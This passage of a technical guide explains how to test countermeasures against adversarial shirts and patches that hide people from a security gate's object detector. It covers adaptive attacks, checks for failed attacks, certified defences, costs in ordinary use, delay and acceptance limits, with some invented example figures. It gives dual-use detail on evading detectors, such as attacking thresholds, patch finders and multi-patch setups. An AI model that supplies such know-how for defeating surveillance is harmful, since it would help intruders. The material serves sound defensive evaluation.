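| Attack with a penalty for strong patterns | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Attack with low contrast | 58.78 | 92.71 |

Without any defence, the AP under attack was 36.99. ASD alone raised it by 46.8 points against the replayed patch but by only 21.8 points against the strongest adaptive patch. If the developers had stopped after the first two adaptive attacks, which gave almost the same result, they would have overestimated the AP under attack by about 13 points.

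Adding adversarial training to ASD changed which attack was strongest. The low-contrast patch was the most damaging to ASD alone and the least damaging to the combination, probably because adversarial training had prepared the detector for such faint changes. A supplier who adds a second countermeasure therefore needs to rerun all the attacks, not just the one that worked best before, and perhaps design a new one for the combination.

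The same developers tested ASD on videos of people in printed adversarial clothes. The defended detector reached an AP of 100% against both types of clothing, but other researchers had made those clothes to attack undefended detectors. In digital tests with adaptive patterns of the same two types, its AP was only 70.08% and 54.64%. Printing and filming usually weaken an attack, which could explain part of this difference. But the undefended detector's AP was below 6% in the videos too, so the printed clothes had lost little of their effect on it. Most of the difference probably comes from reusing attacks that were not designed against ASD.

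The paper describes replayed attacks as weaker but more realistic. They are easier to test, since making new clothes for each defence takes time and money. But the 100% result is weak evidence of how the combination would handle clothes designed against it, given how adversarial training performed in the earlier clothing study.

### Robustness that may come from weak attacks

Zheng and colleagues added adaptive attacks to their benchmark of patch defences and found that the attacks substantially bypassed many defences, with SAC among the easiest to beat. PAD was largely unaffected, and DIFFender resisted the attacks better than NutNet. They also rated Zmask and Jedi as relatively robust, because a patch that avoids the traits these methods detect is much less effective against the detector.

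Their explanations for PAD and DIFFender are a reason for caution. Their attack couldn't compute gradients through PAD's large segmentation model, and DIFFender's randomness made it hard to optimise a patch. Athalye and colleagues had identified both problems as causes of false robustness in classifiers. Both defences may be robust, but the attack would also have failed if it couldn't find a useful gradient.

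Zheng and colleagues replicated the adaptive attacks from the original papers for five defences, including SAC, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, and designed new attacks for the rest, according to the supplement. In the 2020 study, developers' own attacks were inadequate for all thirteen classifier defences, so the five replicated attacks may understate what a determined outsider could do.

The finding about Jedi also seems to depend on the form of the attack. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* reports that, in tests with Faster R-CNN, Jedi had an AP of 64.40 against adaptive patches, better than ASD alone, but 2.30 against adaptive patterns covering all of a person's clothing.

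### Designing new shirts for the gate

The testers first list every difference between the original and the changed detector. In the gate example, suppose the supplier has added a patch finder that blanks out suspicious regions before the image reaches the detector, and has retrained the detector on partly blanked-out images. The list should also include changes with no defensive purpose, such as a new resizing step. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that such additions can block an attack program by accident, which the testers might mistake for robustness.

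The testers run the first search against the whole pipeline because an attacker at the gate would face all of it. If they leave out a component that is hard to work with, they are attacking a stand-in model, and a pattern that fools the stand-in may fail against the real system. If they can't compute a gradient through the patch finder, they need either a good approximation of that gradient or a search that uses only the pipeline's output.

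A second search concentrates on the patch finder. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defences often depend on one or two parts, and that an attack on those parts can be simpler and stronger. A fixed threshold is a natural target. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) note in *SpaNN* that an attacker can design inputs that look normal at that threshold. The low-contrast attack on ASD did this. SpaNN examines an image at many thresholds to make such an attack harder.

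The testers should then vary the form of the attack. Byrd Victorica and colleagues point out that many defences assume a single patch per object or even per image. The gate operator's shirts have a patch on each side, and several people may wear them at once. Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences against patches of different shapes, and all nine did worst against a rectangular patch from an attack called AdvCloak. SAC's AP was 4.17 with this patch and 48.89 with a square one from another attack. The two patches also came from different optimisation methods, so shape may not explain the difference, but a test with the square patch alone would have missed the weakness.

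Running several similar attacks adds little information. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second model to check an image classifier's answers. On the CIFAR-10 image set, three attacks that limited the change to each pixel got past this second model in about 57% of cases, even though it had seen only one of them in training. An attack that limited the total change to the image got past it in 95.63% of cases. On another set, STL-10, that same attack was the least successful, at 37.60% compared with about 51% for the other three. It would have been hard to guess in advance which form was the most dangerous.

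The testers also need transferred attacks, which use patterns made for other models. Examples include the old shirts and patterns made for a different defended detector or for several detectors together, like the fourth set of clothes in the study by Zhang and colleagues. These attacks are especially useful if the countermeasure interferes with gradients, because the search for a pattern uses a model whose gradients still work.

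Each search gets the full 200 hours of computing in the operator's test record. Splitting those hours among the searches would underestimate an attacker who chose the best approach first. The testers should print more than one of the patterns, because the ranking can change once they are on fabric. Jedi had the best AP of the nine defences against the pattern for all three detectors in the digital clothing test, but came fifth once the pattern was on real clothes.

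The operator stages the 40 scenes again with the new shirts and runs both detectors. The original detector again finds 380 of 400 appearances in ordinary clothes. The changed detector's invented results are as follows.

| Shirts | Changed detector finds |
|---|---|
| Old shirts | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Pattern made for another defended detector | 312 of 400 (78%) |
| Pattern made against the whole pipeline | 276 of 400 (69%) |
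| Pattern made to escape the patch finder | 248 of 400 (62%) |

The detection rate under adaptive attack is the worst result, 62%, so the residual drop is 95 − 62 = 33 percentage points. With the old shirts alone, the drop was 10 points. If the results of people in the same scene have a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the 33-point drop is about 23 to 43 points.

The original detector found 45% of wearers under the strongest attack on it, and the changed detector finds 62% under the strongest attack designed against it. This reduces the improvement from 40 points to 17, so the countermeasure closes 34% of the drop in detection rather than 80%. It still makes an attack harder, but an attacker who studies it can hide from the camera in more than a third of appearances.

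### Signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons

If a new shirt hides hardly anyone, the countermeasure may be good or the search may have gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a faulty search: an attack that takes many small steps does worse than a single-step attack; an attack with full access does worse than one that sees only the output; random changes succeed where the optimised attack fails; allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful; and even unlimited changes don't always succeed.

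For shirts, the testers can run most of these checks by computer before printing anything.

| Check | Result if the search works |
|---|---|
| Run the same program against the original detector | It hides about as many people as the old shirts |
| Replace the pattern with random ones | The random patterns hide fewer people |
| Enlarge the pattern and optimise it again | It hides more people, and nearly everyone once it covers the whole body |
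| Compare with patterns made for other models | The pattern made with full access hides more people |
| Double the computing time | The result hardly changes |

The fourth check fails if the pattern made for another defended detector hides more people than the two new patterns do. In the gate example it hides fewer, which is reassuring. The last check can conflict with the budget, because a search may still be improving after 200 hours. The operator can then report the result for an attacker with that budget, but should add that a longer search would probably find a stronger pattern.

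Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automated checks of this kind in *Indicators of Attack Failure* and proposed an order for them. Before the attack, their software uses a few images to check whether a gradient exists and whether tiny random changes to an image make the model's scores change sharply. If either check raises a warning, running the full attack would waste time.

After the attack, the software checks for three faults. The attack may have found a successful image but returned a later, unsuccessful one. It may have stopped too early, which the software flags if the last ten steps still contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. Or it may have fooled a stand-in model but not the real one. If none of these applies and the attack still fails, the testers remove all limits on how much it can change the image, and if it fails even then, it has got stuck.

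Pintor and colleagues found the first of these faults in versions of a standard attack in the four most widely used software libraries, so a supplier could make this error without writing faulty code itself.

A search that passes all these checks can still be too weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the five signs as a conclusive test, because the signs don't catch every case. Pintor and colleagues say the same of their own indicators and compare them to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. The checks are good at exposing a bad attack, so they are most useful when the countermeasure appears to have done very well.

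### Does the test assume too much of the attacker?

Someone who buys a patterned shirt online probably doesn't know which detector a camera runs, let alone which countermeasure protects it. An operator could reasonably object that a test that gives the attacker full access measures a threat the system may never face.

The usual reply is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defender to keep some information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. An encryption key can meet both conditions, but the design of a countermeasure fails the first because the operator would need a new countermeasure after a leak like the one at Flock.

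An attacker may also succeed without knowing the countermeasure. In the clothing study, feature clipping barely reduced the success of clothes made for the undefended detector, and LGS failed against clothes made for a different defence. However, adversarial training did stop clothes made without knowledge of it, which succeeded in only 5.47% and 7.81% of frames. The benefit of keeping a countermeasure secret therefore depends on the countermeasure, and measuring that benefit requires testing attacks made with and without knowledge of it.

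*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says tests with non-adaptive attacks are of very limited use. That seems right for a developer who wants to show that a defence is robust, but too strict for the gate operator, who also wants to know how well the detector works against shirts already on sale. At the gate, the changed detector finds 85% of people in these old shirts and 62% of people in the strongest new ones. The operator should report both figures, because the 23-point difference is protection that depends on attackers not adapting to the countermeasure.

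### Does the testing ever end?

A stronger objection is that adaptive testing can never be complete. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone could build a weak defence that stops it, so no fixed set of attacks can be enough. Automation doesn't solve this problem either. AutoAttack, the leading automated tool at the time, had been used on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly defeated two that they broke completely.

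This makes a bad result more informative than a good one, because a single shirt that hides people proves a weakness, while ten failed shirts do not rule one out. Likewise, the 62% at the gate is an estimate of the most that the changed detector can achieve against a well-informed attacker, and another pattern could lower it further.

The operator doesn't need to rule out every conceivable attack. The test record specifies the attacker's goal, level of access and budget, and competent testers can usefully estimate what such an attacker could do by using that budget in several different ways. It helps if the testers don't work for the supplier and have a reason to want the attack to succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against following even its own checklist mechanically, since some ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item.

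### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence removes the need to keep searching for new attacks by proving that no attack within certain limits can succeed. ObjectSeeker, for example, cuts an image in two along each of many horizontal and vertical lines and runs the detector on the pieces. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, the piece on the other side is free of it. If the detector can recognise the person from that piece, the pattern on the patch makes no difference, however well it is optimised.

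Zheng and colleagues compared two certified defences with nine ordinary ones, using patches from the T-SEA attack. The table shows part of their results.

| AP@0.5 for people | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.20 | 29.83 | 43.67 | 41.04 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.50 | 68.32 | 70.63 | 70.04 |
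| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.16 | 68.91 | 71.45 | 71.03 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 84.74 | 81.31 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 86.12 | 83.57 |

The certified defences lost less than a point when a second patch appeared, while PAD lost 3 to 6 points. Even so, PAD and NutNet scored much higher throughout. The comparison probably favours these two, because the patches don't seem to have been redesigned to get around any of the defences. An adaptive attack could greatly lower NutNet's score, but it couldn't break a certified defence's guarantee if the proof behind it is valid.

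The scores for DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker were measured against one attack and are not guaranteed. A guarantee has to hold for every possible patch within the limits, so the guaranteed score would be the same or lower. An operator who wants to rely on the proof should ask the supplier for the guaranteed score.

The limits can be narrow. ObjectSeeker's basic version covers only one patch. Byrd Victorica and colleagues note that the extension to two patches takes a lot of computation and, unlike the basic version, requires prior knowledge of the patch. For three patches, the benchmark has no certified results, while NutNet still had an AP above 81 on both detectors.

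According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the proofs for certified defences usually cover a specific set of images and guarantee nothing about others. For the gate, the supplier might prove that a single 40 × 50 cm patch can't hide a person in, say, 200 of the 400 recorded appearances. The proof wouldn't cover two people who arrive together in patterned shirts, a pattern that covers someone from neck to ankle, or anyone who walks through the gate the next day.

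## What the countermeasure costs in ordinary use

Hardly any of the delivery drivers, contractors and employees who walk through the gate will be wearing an adversarial shirt, so a small fault in ordinary use could do the operator more harm over a year than the attack does. Testing on clean scenes showed one such fault, a drop of 2 percentage points in detection. Those tests can't show faults that appear only with boldly patterned clothes, with objects other than people, or when frames arrive faster than the detector can process them.

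### Harmless patterns on clothes

A countermeasure that reacts to adversarial patterns may also react to ordinary patterned clothing, such as a checked shirt. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested this by dressing computer-generated people in random textures not optimised to fool a detector. The table shows some results for Faster R-CNN and for FCOS, a one-stage detector.

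| AP@0.5 for people in random textures | Faster R-CNN | FCOS |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.52 | 63.67 |
| SAC | 48.46 | 29.60 |
| UDF | 73.25 | 76.15 |
| NAPGuard | 87.35 | 62.46 |
| Adversarial training | 93.72 | 91.56 |

When people wore shirts and trousers covered in a random texture, SAC lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 40 points and FCOS's by 34. SAC learned to recognise noise-like regions, and clothing like this is one large noise-like region, so SAC probably blanked out most of the person. On ordinary photographs it seems to do no damage. Zheng and colleagues measured the same AP of 96.92 for Faster R-CNN with and without it.

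UDF, which puts a trained frame around the image, made one detector worse in ordinary use and the other better. Adversarial training improved both, so a defence doesn't have to weaken ordinary performance.

Testing only with adversarial clothes can't show whether the attack or the defence made the detector miss people. Faster R-CNN with SAC had an AP of 0.43 against adversarial textures, either because the textures fooled the detector or because SAC erased the people wearing them. Harmless patterns rule out the first explanation, so if the original detector finds people wearing harmless patterns and the changed one doesn't, the countermeasure caused the misses.

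If $H_0$ and $H_1$ are the original and changed detectors' results with a harmless pattern, the residual drop splits into three parts:

$$C_0 - A_1 = (C_0 - H_0) + (H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - A_1)$$

The first part is how much a bold pattern reduces the original detector's performance even without an attack. The second is how much the countermeasure worsens detection of people wearing such patterns, and the third is the further reduction caused by the optimised pattern.

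At the gate, the operator films people in four kinds of harmless clothes, with these invented results.

| Clothes, 100 appearances each | Original detector finds | Changed detector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Checked shirts | 94 | 92 |
| Floral prints | 95 | 92 |
| High-visibility vests | 96 | 93 |
| Shirts with the attack pattern scrambled | 93 | 82 |

With the scrambled shirts as the control, the residual drop of 10 points for the old shirts splits into 2 + 11 − 3. The optimised pattern does no measurably greater harm than a scrambled one (the −3 is well within random error), so nearly all the remaining misses come from the countermeasure's reaction to busy patterns. The supplier could perhaps recover some of them by making the patch finder less sensitive. The first three rows matter more for everyday use, because people don't wear scrambled attack patterns to work. Those rows show a loss of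 2 to 3 points, about the same as in the clean scenes.

A control that works for testing an attack may be too plain for testing a defence. In a road test, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* had a pedestrian hold a blank sheet of paper, and the detector still found the person with a confidence above 0.9. This showed that the paper itself didn't hide anyone, but a blank sheet would give a patch finder little to react to. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used grey, white and random-noise patches, which are a better mixture for testing a defence.

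A control can also affect the detector. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated self-driving car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. They altered a picture of a red camellia so that a detector would take it for a stop sign, and put half of it on each of two pedestrians walking alongside the car. The car stopped in 5 of 10 runs with the altered flower, 3 of 10 with the unaltered flower and 1 of 10 with plain shirts. A red flower looks somewhat like a stop sign, and the difference between five and three stops could easily be chance. Printed faces or figures on control shirts could likewise affect the gate operator's detector, so the operator should avoid them.

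Controls can also reveal a bad measure. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a random texture did not change the collision rates of four driving models, yet the attack success rate for one of them reached 100%.

### People mistaken for patches

PAD tended to mistake people for patches, so many defences that had done worse than PAD in the digital benchmark did better in the physical tests. Zheng and colleagues found the cause by looking at PAD's masks.

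The method described in *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests how a countermeasure can interfere with ordinary use. PAD compares each small window of the image with its neighbours and treats a window as suspicious if it shares little information with them. It also recompresses the image at several quality levels, because a region from a different source often changes by a different amount. It then divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model and blacks out every region that overlaps enough with the suspicious area.

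The compression clue is probably weaker for a printed patch than for a pasted one, because the camera compresses the print together with everything around it. A person can also differ sharply from the background and form a clear region. If enough of that region looks suspicious, PAD removes the whole person, including the parts the detector could have used to recognise them.

PAD lowered AP on clean photographs by only 1.3 points on average across 11 detectors, so those results gave little indication of this problem. The operator should therefore save the countermeasure's masks during the staged scenes and count how many people in ordinary clothes they mostly cover. At the gate, the changed detector missed 14 people in the clean scenes whom the original found. If masks covered most of those people, the patch finder needs work; otherwise, the retraining is a more likely cause.

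### People who aren't there

A countermeasure can also fail to stop false alarms, or add to them. Zheng and colleagues tested this with an appearing attack, using a patch designed to make YOLOv2 report a person. They pasted the patch at random places in photographs without people and counted it as a real person when scoring, so a higher AP means a worse result.

| AP@0.5 for the false person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
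|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.43 | 23.36 | 12.93 | 2.99 | 10.59 |
| Adyolo | 35.13 | 25.84 | 14.48 | 4.65 | 13.25 |
| SAC | 18.23 | 24.07 | 10.96 | 7.01 | 6.20 |
| DIFFender | 6.72 | 11.29 | 0.81 | 12.58 | 0.86 |
| PAD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NutNet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adyolo did worse than no defence on every detector tested except YOLOv2. Its patch finder is a YOLOv2 model with an added "patch" class, and it can still detect people. The appearing patch makes this model detect a person instead of a patch, so the patch reaches the main detector unmasked. This explains why Adyolo doesn't help, but not why the scores rise slightly.

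PAD and NutNet have no "person" class for the patch to confuse, so they can blank it out whatever it is meant to do. However, their perfect scores come only from tests with a replayed patch made against YOLOv2.

Zheng and colleagues write that only Adyolo worsened the results, but their figures for SSD also rose with SAC and DIFFender. The patch had little effect on SSD even without a defence, so a defence had little room to improve the results and more room to worsen them.

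A countermeasure can increase false alarms even when there is no attack, particularly if it tries to recover people to whom the detector gave low scores. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that runs up to ten randomly varied versions of a detector on each frame. Keeping every box that any version drew cut the attack success rate on stop signs from 72.8% to 19.5%, but it also lowered AP@0.5 over all object classes on clean images from 0.562 to 0.424, partly because the false boxes added up. A more selective rule for combining the boxes brought AP back to 0.541 with the same protection.

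The gate operator needs two tests. In the first, the operator hangs appearing patches, which are meant to make the detector report people who aren't there, on the fence while nobody is in view and counts the false detections. In the second, the operator runs both the original and the changed detector on a long recording of ordinary activity and counts the false alarms. In the invented example, 24 hours of footage produce 36 false alarms with the original detector (1.5 per hour) and 42 with the changed one (1.75 per hour).

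### Other classes and tighter boxes

The gate camera's software may also have to detect vehicles and bicycles. A countermeasure tested only on people could make it worse at detecting them without anyone noticing.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* reports a person AP on clean photographs of 96.21 for an undefended Faster R-CNN and 96.12 for one with both ASD and adversarial training, so the defence appears to barely reduce accuracy in detecting people. But on COCO, which has 80 object classes, the paper reports that mean AP fell from 0.374 to 0.349, a loss of about 7%.

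The lower figure is for Faster R-CNN with ASD and adversarial training, but the paper doesn't name the model that scored 0.374. It was probably the undefended, conventionally trained Faster R-CNN, since such models often score near that. If it was the adversarially trained detector without ASD, the 7% drop would be due to ASD alone, and any drop from adversarial training would be additional.

The COCO score and the person score cover different numbers of classes and use different photographs. The COCO score is also an average over ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95, so a box with an overlap of 0.6 counts as correct under three of them and wrong under seven. Wu and colleagues' results for YOLO-small show the effect of stricter scoring separately.

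| All COCO classes, clean images | AP@0.5 | Mean AP, overlap 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| SAC | 0.558 | 0.369 |
| Adversarial training with patches on people | 0.539 | 0.344 |
| LGS | 0.472 | 0.301 |

Adversarial training lowered AP@0.5 by 4% and the stricter score by 7%, which suggests that some boxes were still on the right object but fitted it less closely. LGS lowered AP@0.5 by 16%, whereas in the ASD paper it lowered Faster R-CNN's person AP by only 0.3 points. Differences in detectors and images may explain part of that gap, but a result for people is a poor guide to results for other classes.

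A comparison can also hide accuracy that was lost before the baseline was measured. The ASD paper uses a different internal network for YOLOv8 in adversarial training because the original one lost too much accuracy on clean images. The resulting detector had a clean person AP of 66.25, and adding ASD lowered it to 64.70. The paper gives no clean result for a conventionally trained YOLOv8, so readers can't tell how much adversarial training had already reduced accuracy.

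The operator should compare the changed detector with the one now in service on every class anyone at the site uses. A stricter overlap threshold matters only if something depends on the exact position of the box, such as software that decides whether a person has crossed a line.

### Delay

The PAD defence needed about 30 seconds per image in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. A camera that records ten frames a second delivers 300 new frames in that time. If the system processes every frame in order, an hour of video takes twelve and a half days. If it always skips to the latest frame, it processes two frames a minute. A visitor who crosses the camera's view of the gate in seven seconds has only about a one-in-four chance of being in a processed frame, and will have walked another 40 metres before the result is ready. Running 300 copies of PAD in parallel would keep up with the camera, but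 every alert would still arrive 30 seconds late.

PAD is slow partly because it measures how much neighbouring windows have in common. This requires counting pairs of brightness values, and the number of possible pairs is the square of the number of values. To measure how varied a single window is, a program only has to count how often each value occurs.

ASD is much faster, though it still increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on one graphics card. At ten frames a second per camera, a card that previously served four cameras could now serve only one. A simpler version of ASD took 23.3 milliseconds, but its AP against an adaptive patch was 78.91 instead of 88.00. The operator should check that a supplier's figures for speed and robustness come from the same version.

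Running times in milliseconds depend on the hardware, so Wu and colleagues express them as multiples of the undefended detector's time. LGS took 1.1 times as long, SAC 5.6 times and ObjectSeeker, the certified defence, 96.6 times. The undefended detector runs at 66.9 frames a second on their small vehicle computer. If the same ratio held there, ObjectSeeker would need about 1.4 seconds per frame.

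Average speed doesn't show how long the slowest frames take. AdROD-II, a version of AdROD, normally runs a single detector and activates the others only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. In normal use, it takes 1.03 times as long as the undefended detector. Under attack, it averaged 13.9 frames a second, or 72 milliseconds per frame, which is within the paper's 100-millisecond deadline. But the paper's formula gives about 196 milliseconds when all ten detectors have to run, and this longest delay would occur during an attack.

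The operator should time the whole pipeline on the computer at the gate, in crowded scenes and with patterned shirts in view, and record the slowest frames as well as the average. In the invented example, the countermeasure raises the average time per frame from 40 to 70 milliseconds, and the slowest frames take 95, which is just fast enough for ten frames a second.

Delay can also cause errors when a system combines several sensors. In an experiment in *SoK* (2025), delaying a car's laser scanner data by one second made the combined system miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

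### From missed frames to missed alerts

A guard at the gate responds to alerts, which a single missed frame may not affect. Suppose two detectors have the same detection rate of 50%, each finding a visitor in 25 of 50 frames, but one detects the visitor in every other frame and the other in the first 25. If the system raises an alert after three detections in a row, the first detector never triggers it, while the second does so within 0.3 seconds. If the system instead tracks each person and allows gaps of up to three frames, the first detector keeps track of the visitor throughout, while the second loses them halfway.

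Researchers have mostly studied this question with self-driving cars. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed attacks on stop signs and fed the detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, yet the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked badly near the distance at which the car had to brake. At 30 mph, it had to start braking about 15 metres before the sign, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. When Wang and colleagues designed an attack around the car's behaviour, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

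Their simulation probably underestimates the danger, because it dropped each detection at random. If a detector misses 80% of frames independently, the chance of 20 misses in a row is only about 1%. Real misses cluster, because the pattern, distance and light hardly change from one frame to the next. In the road test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, one detector missed the pedestrian continuously for more than two seconds once the car was within 4 metres.

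Tracking can't bridge such a long gap reliably. *PaniCar* (2025) combined Faster R-CNN with three trackers to see whether they would make up for detections lost to the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, and they did not. A tracker links new detections to earlier ones, so it has little to work with when the detections stop. In *RACF* (2026), patches that covered at least 90% of a stop sign suppressed detection throughout the braking phase, and the car always braked too late or not at all. (A patch that large also simply covers the sign.)

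False detections also have to last before they make a car stop. In the camellia experiment by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, a single pedestrian with the altered flower increased the number of stop-sign detections but didn't stop the car in any of 10 runs. Two pedestrians standing still didn't stop it either. The car stopped only when two pedestrians kept pace with it and stayed in view.

Wu and colleagues tested a defence, AdROD, at this level. Without an attack, their simulated car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with or without AdROD. With a patch on the sign, the undefended car missed more stops as its speed increased, while AdROD-II missed none up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed one, and it missed more when the researchers slowed image processing from 20 frames a second to between 5 and 10. AdROD-I, which runs all ten detectors on every frame,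 missed none even then. AdROD-II reacts only after it has detected the sign, lost it and waited three frames, and at higher speeds that delay can use up the braking distance.

The operator can replay continuous video of each visit to the gate through the complete alarm system and record whether an alert occurs, how long it takes and the longest period in which the detector loses the visitor. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) argues for measuring attacks at the level of tracks because an attack can break one track into several and create false ones. Its measures include MOTA, which combines misses, false alarms and identity switches, and IDF1, which measures how consistently the tracker keeps the same identity for the same object. These measures are also useful when there is no attack. A countermeasure that briefly masks an employee in a checked shirt may barely change the detection rate, but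 if the tracker treats each reappearance as a new arrival, the guard receives three alerts for one person.

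## Choosing between adoption and further verification

The gate operator now has results for clean scenes, old and new shirts, harmless clothes, false alarms and delay. The operator adopts the changed detector if it passes every check on ordinary use and the whole 95% interval for its worst residual drop in any test lies within the acceptance limit. Otherwise, the operator verifies further.

The detector has to pass against every shirt, so testing more shirts gives it no extra chances to pass by luck. The operator therefore doesn't need the statistical correction that applies when a supplier submits several versions. However, a good detector can easily fail by bad luck. If a satisfactory detector has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. The remedy is to film enough scenes for each check rather than relax the rule, which would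 also let bad detectors through.

### Where the limits come from

The limit on the residual drop in detection should depend on what happens when the detector misses someone. Suppose the gate operator expects about one intruder a year to wear an adversarial shirt, and patrols catch half of the intruders the detector misses. Site management will accept one undetected intrusion of this kind in ten years. The detector may then miss at most 20% of these intruders, because 1 × 0.20 × 0.5 gives 0.1 undetected intrusions a year, so it must find at least 80%. Since the original detector finds 95% of people in clean scenes, the largest tolerable residual drop is 15 percentage points.

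Similar reasoning gives the limit on clean loss. With five intruders a year in ordinary clothes, a miss rate of 5% leads to one undetected intrusion every eight years. If management will accept one every five years, the miss rate may rise to 8%, a clean loss of 3 percentage points. The guards can check 60 false alarms a day, or 2.5 an hour. Processing any frame may take at most 100 milliseconds, because the camera records ten frames a second.

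All these limits are illustrative. A real operator would have to guess some of the numbers behind them, and the guesses matter a lot. For example, assuming two intruders a year in adversarial shirts instead of one lowers the limit on the residual drop from 15 points to 5. An operator who is unsure should calculate the limit for several plausible values and choose a cautious one.

Aviation engineers also decide how often a component may fail from the consequences of its failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses a camera system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. The pilots look out for the signs themselves, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The safety analysis allots part of this to missed signs, 4 in 10,000 per flight,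 and then halves that figure, mainly because an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average. The pilots are a backup, like the patrols at the gate, and a better backup allows the detector to miss more.

This limit applies to a whole encounter with a sign, during which the system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if it is detected in enough of them. If six detections were required and the detector's errors were independent between images, the detector could miss the sign in 12% of images and the system would still miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. Real misses cluster, so the gate operator can't use this calculation to turn a strict limit on missed intruders into a loose limit on missed frames.

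The operator should write the limits down before the re-test, because someone who has just seen an interval that reaches 17 points can easily find reasons to accept a limit of 20. Car makers who follow ISO 21448, a standard for vehicle functions that can cause harm even when they work as designed, must also set their limits before testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the manufacturer identifies a harmful behaviour, sets a criterion for the acceptable risk, and only then chooses tests and their pass marks. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system may not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions.

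A limit may still change if the facts behind it change, for instance if the site stops its night patrols. The operator should then record the reason and apply the new limit to every detector, including the one already in service.

Setting limits early also lets testers check whether the test is large enough for any detector to pass. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes without cause less than once in a million kilometres, testers would have to drive about three million kilometres without it happening once. The gate operator's test was too small. With 40 scenes, the interval for the clean loss extends about 4 points either way after allowing for similar results within a scene. With a limit of 3 points, the changed detector would have failed even if both detectors had found exactly the same number of people. A small pilot test would have revealed this before anyone staged the 40 scenes.

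### Narrowing or residual drop

A supplier may prefer a contract that specifies the narrowing rather than the remaining drop, since a gain of 40 points sounds better than a drop of 10. For one detector and one attack, the same countermeasure is best by either measure, because both then depend only on how many people the changed detector finds under attack. The choice of measure does affect where the operator sets the threshold for adopting a change, as three invented sites show.

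| Site | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Changed, attacked | Narrowing | Residual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 65% | 60 points | 30 points |
| B | 95% | 78% | 86% | 8 points | 9 points |
| C | 95% | 85% | 85% | 0 points | 10 points |

The countermeasure at site A achieves by far the most, but the camera still misses 35% of the people in adversarial shirts. The countermeasure at site B achieves little, but that was enough. If a miss has the same consequences at both sites, a rule based on narrowing would lead to approving the more dangerous camera and rejecting the safer one.

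Adversarial training in the clothing study by Zhang and colleagues is a real case like site A. It narrowed the gap by about 20 points against the strongest clothes, which is an achievement, but few operators could accept a camera that still misses three quarters of the people it should find.

The improvement can reasonably be used to measure the supplier's work, whether for payment or for comparing research methods, because the supplier didn't choose the original detector and can't be blamed for its weaknesses. But the operator is deciding whether to adopt the change, and so needs to consider the remaining weakness, which benefits an intruder whoever caused it.

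The operator should still calculate the narrowing, because at Site C the residual drop is within 15 points even though the countermeasure has done nothing. Perhaps the shirts were badly printed, or the original detector was already good enough. Either way, the change would slow processing with no benefit. The operator should also require the interval for the narrowing to lie above zero. At the gate, this interval is about 30 to 50 points for the old shirts. For the comparison of the strongest shirts against each detector, where the narrowing is 17 points, it is about 4 to 30.

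The residual drop also has a weakness, because it is measured against the original detector's clean result. If that detector found only 70% of people in clean scenes, the changed one could find just 55% under attack and still meet a 15-point limit. It is safer to also record the lowest acceptable detection rate, which is 80% at the gate.

### The gate camera's results against its limits

The same people appear in the clean scenes and the scenes with old shirts, so the operator can pair the two runs used to calculate the residual drop. The original detector on clean scenes and the changed detector under attack both find the same 328 of the 400 people. The original alone finds another 52 and the changed detector alone finds another 12, a difference of 40 people, or 10 points. With a correlation of 0.3 within scenes, the interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, slightly narrower than the 2 to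 18 obtained by treating the runs as unrelated.

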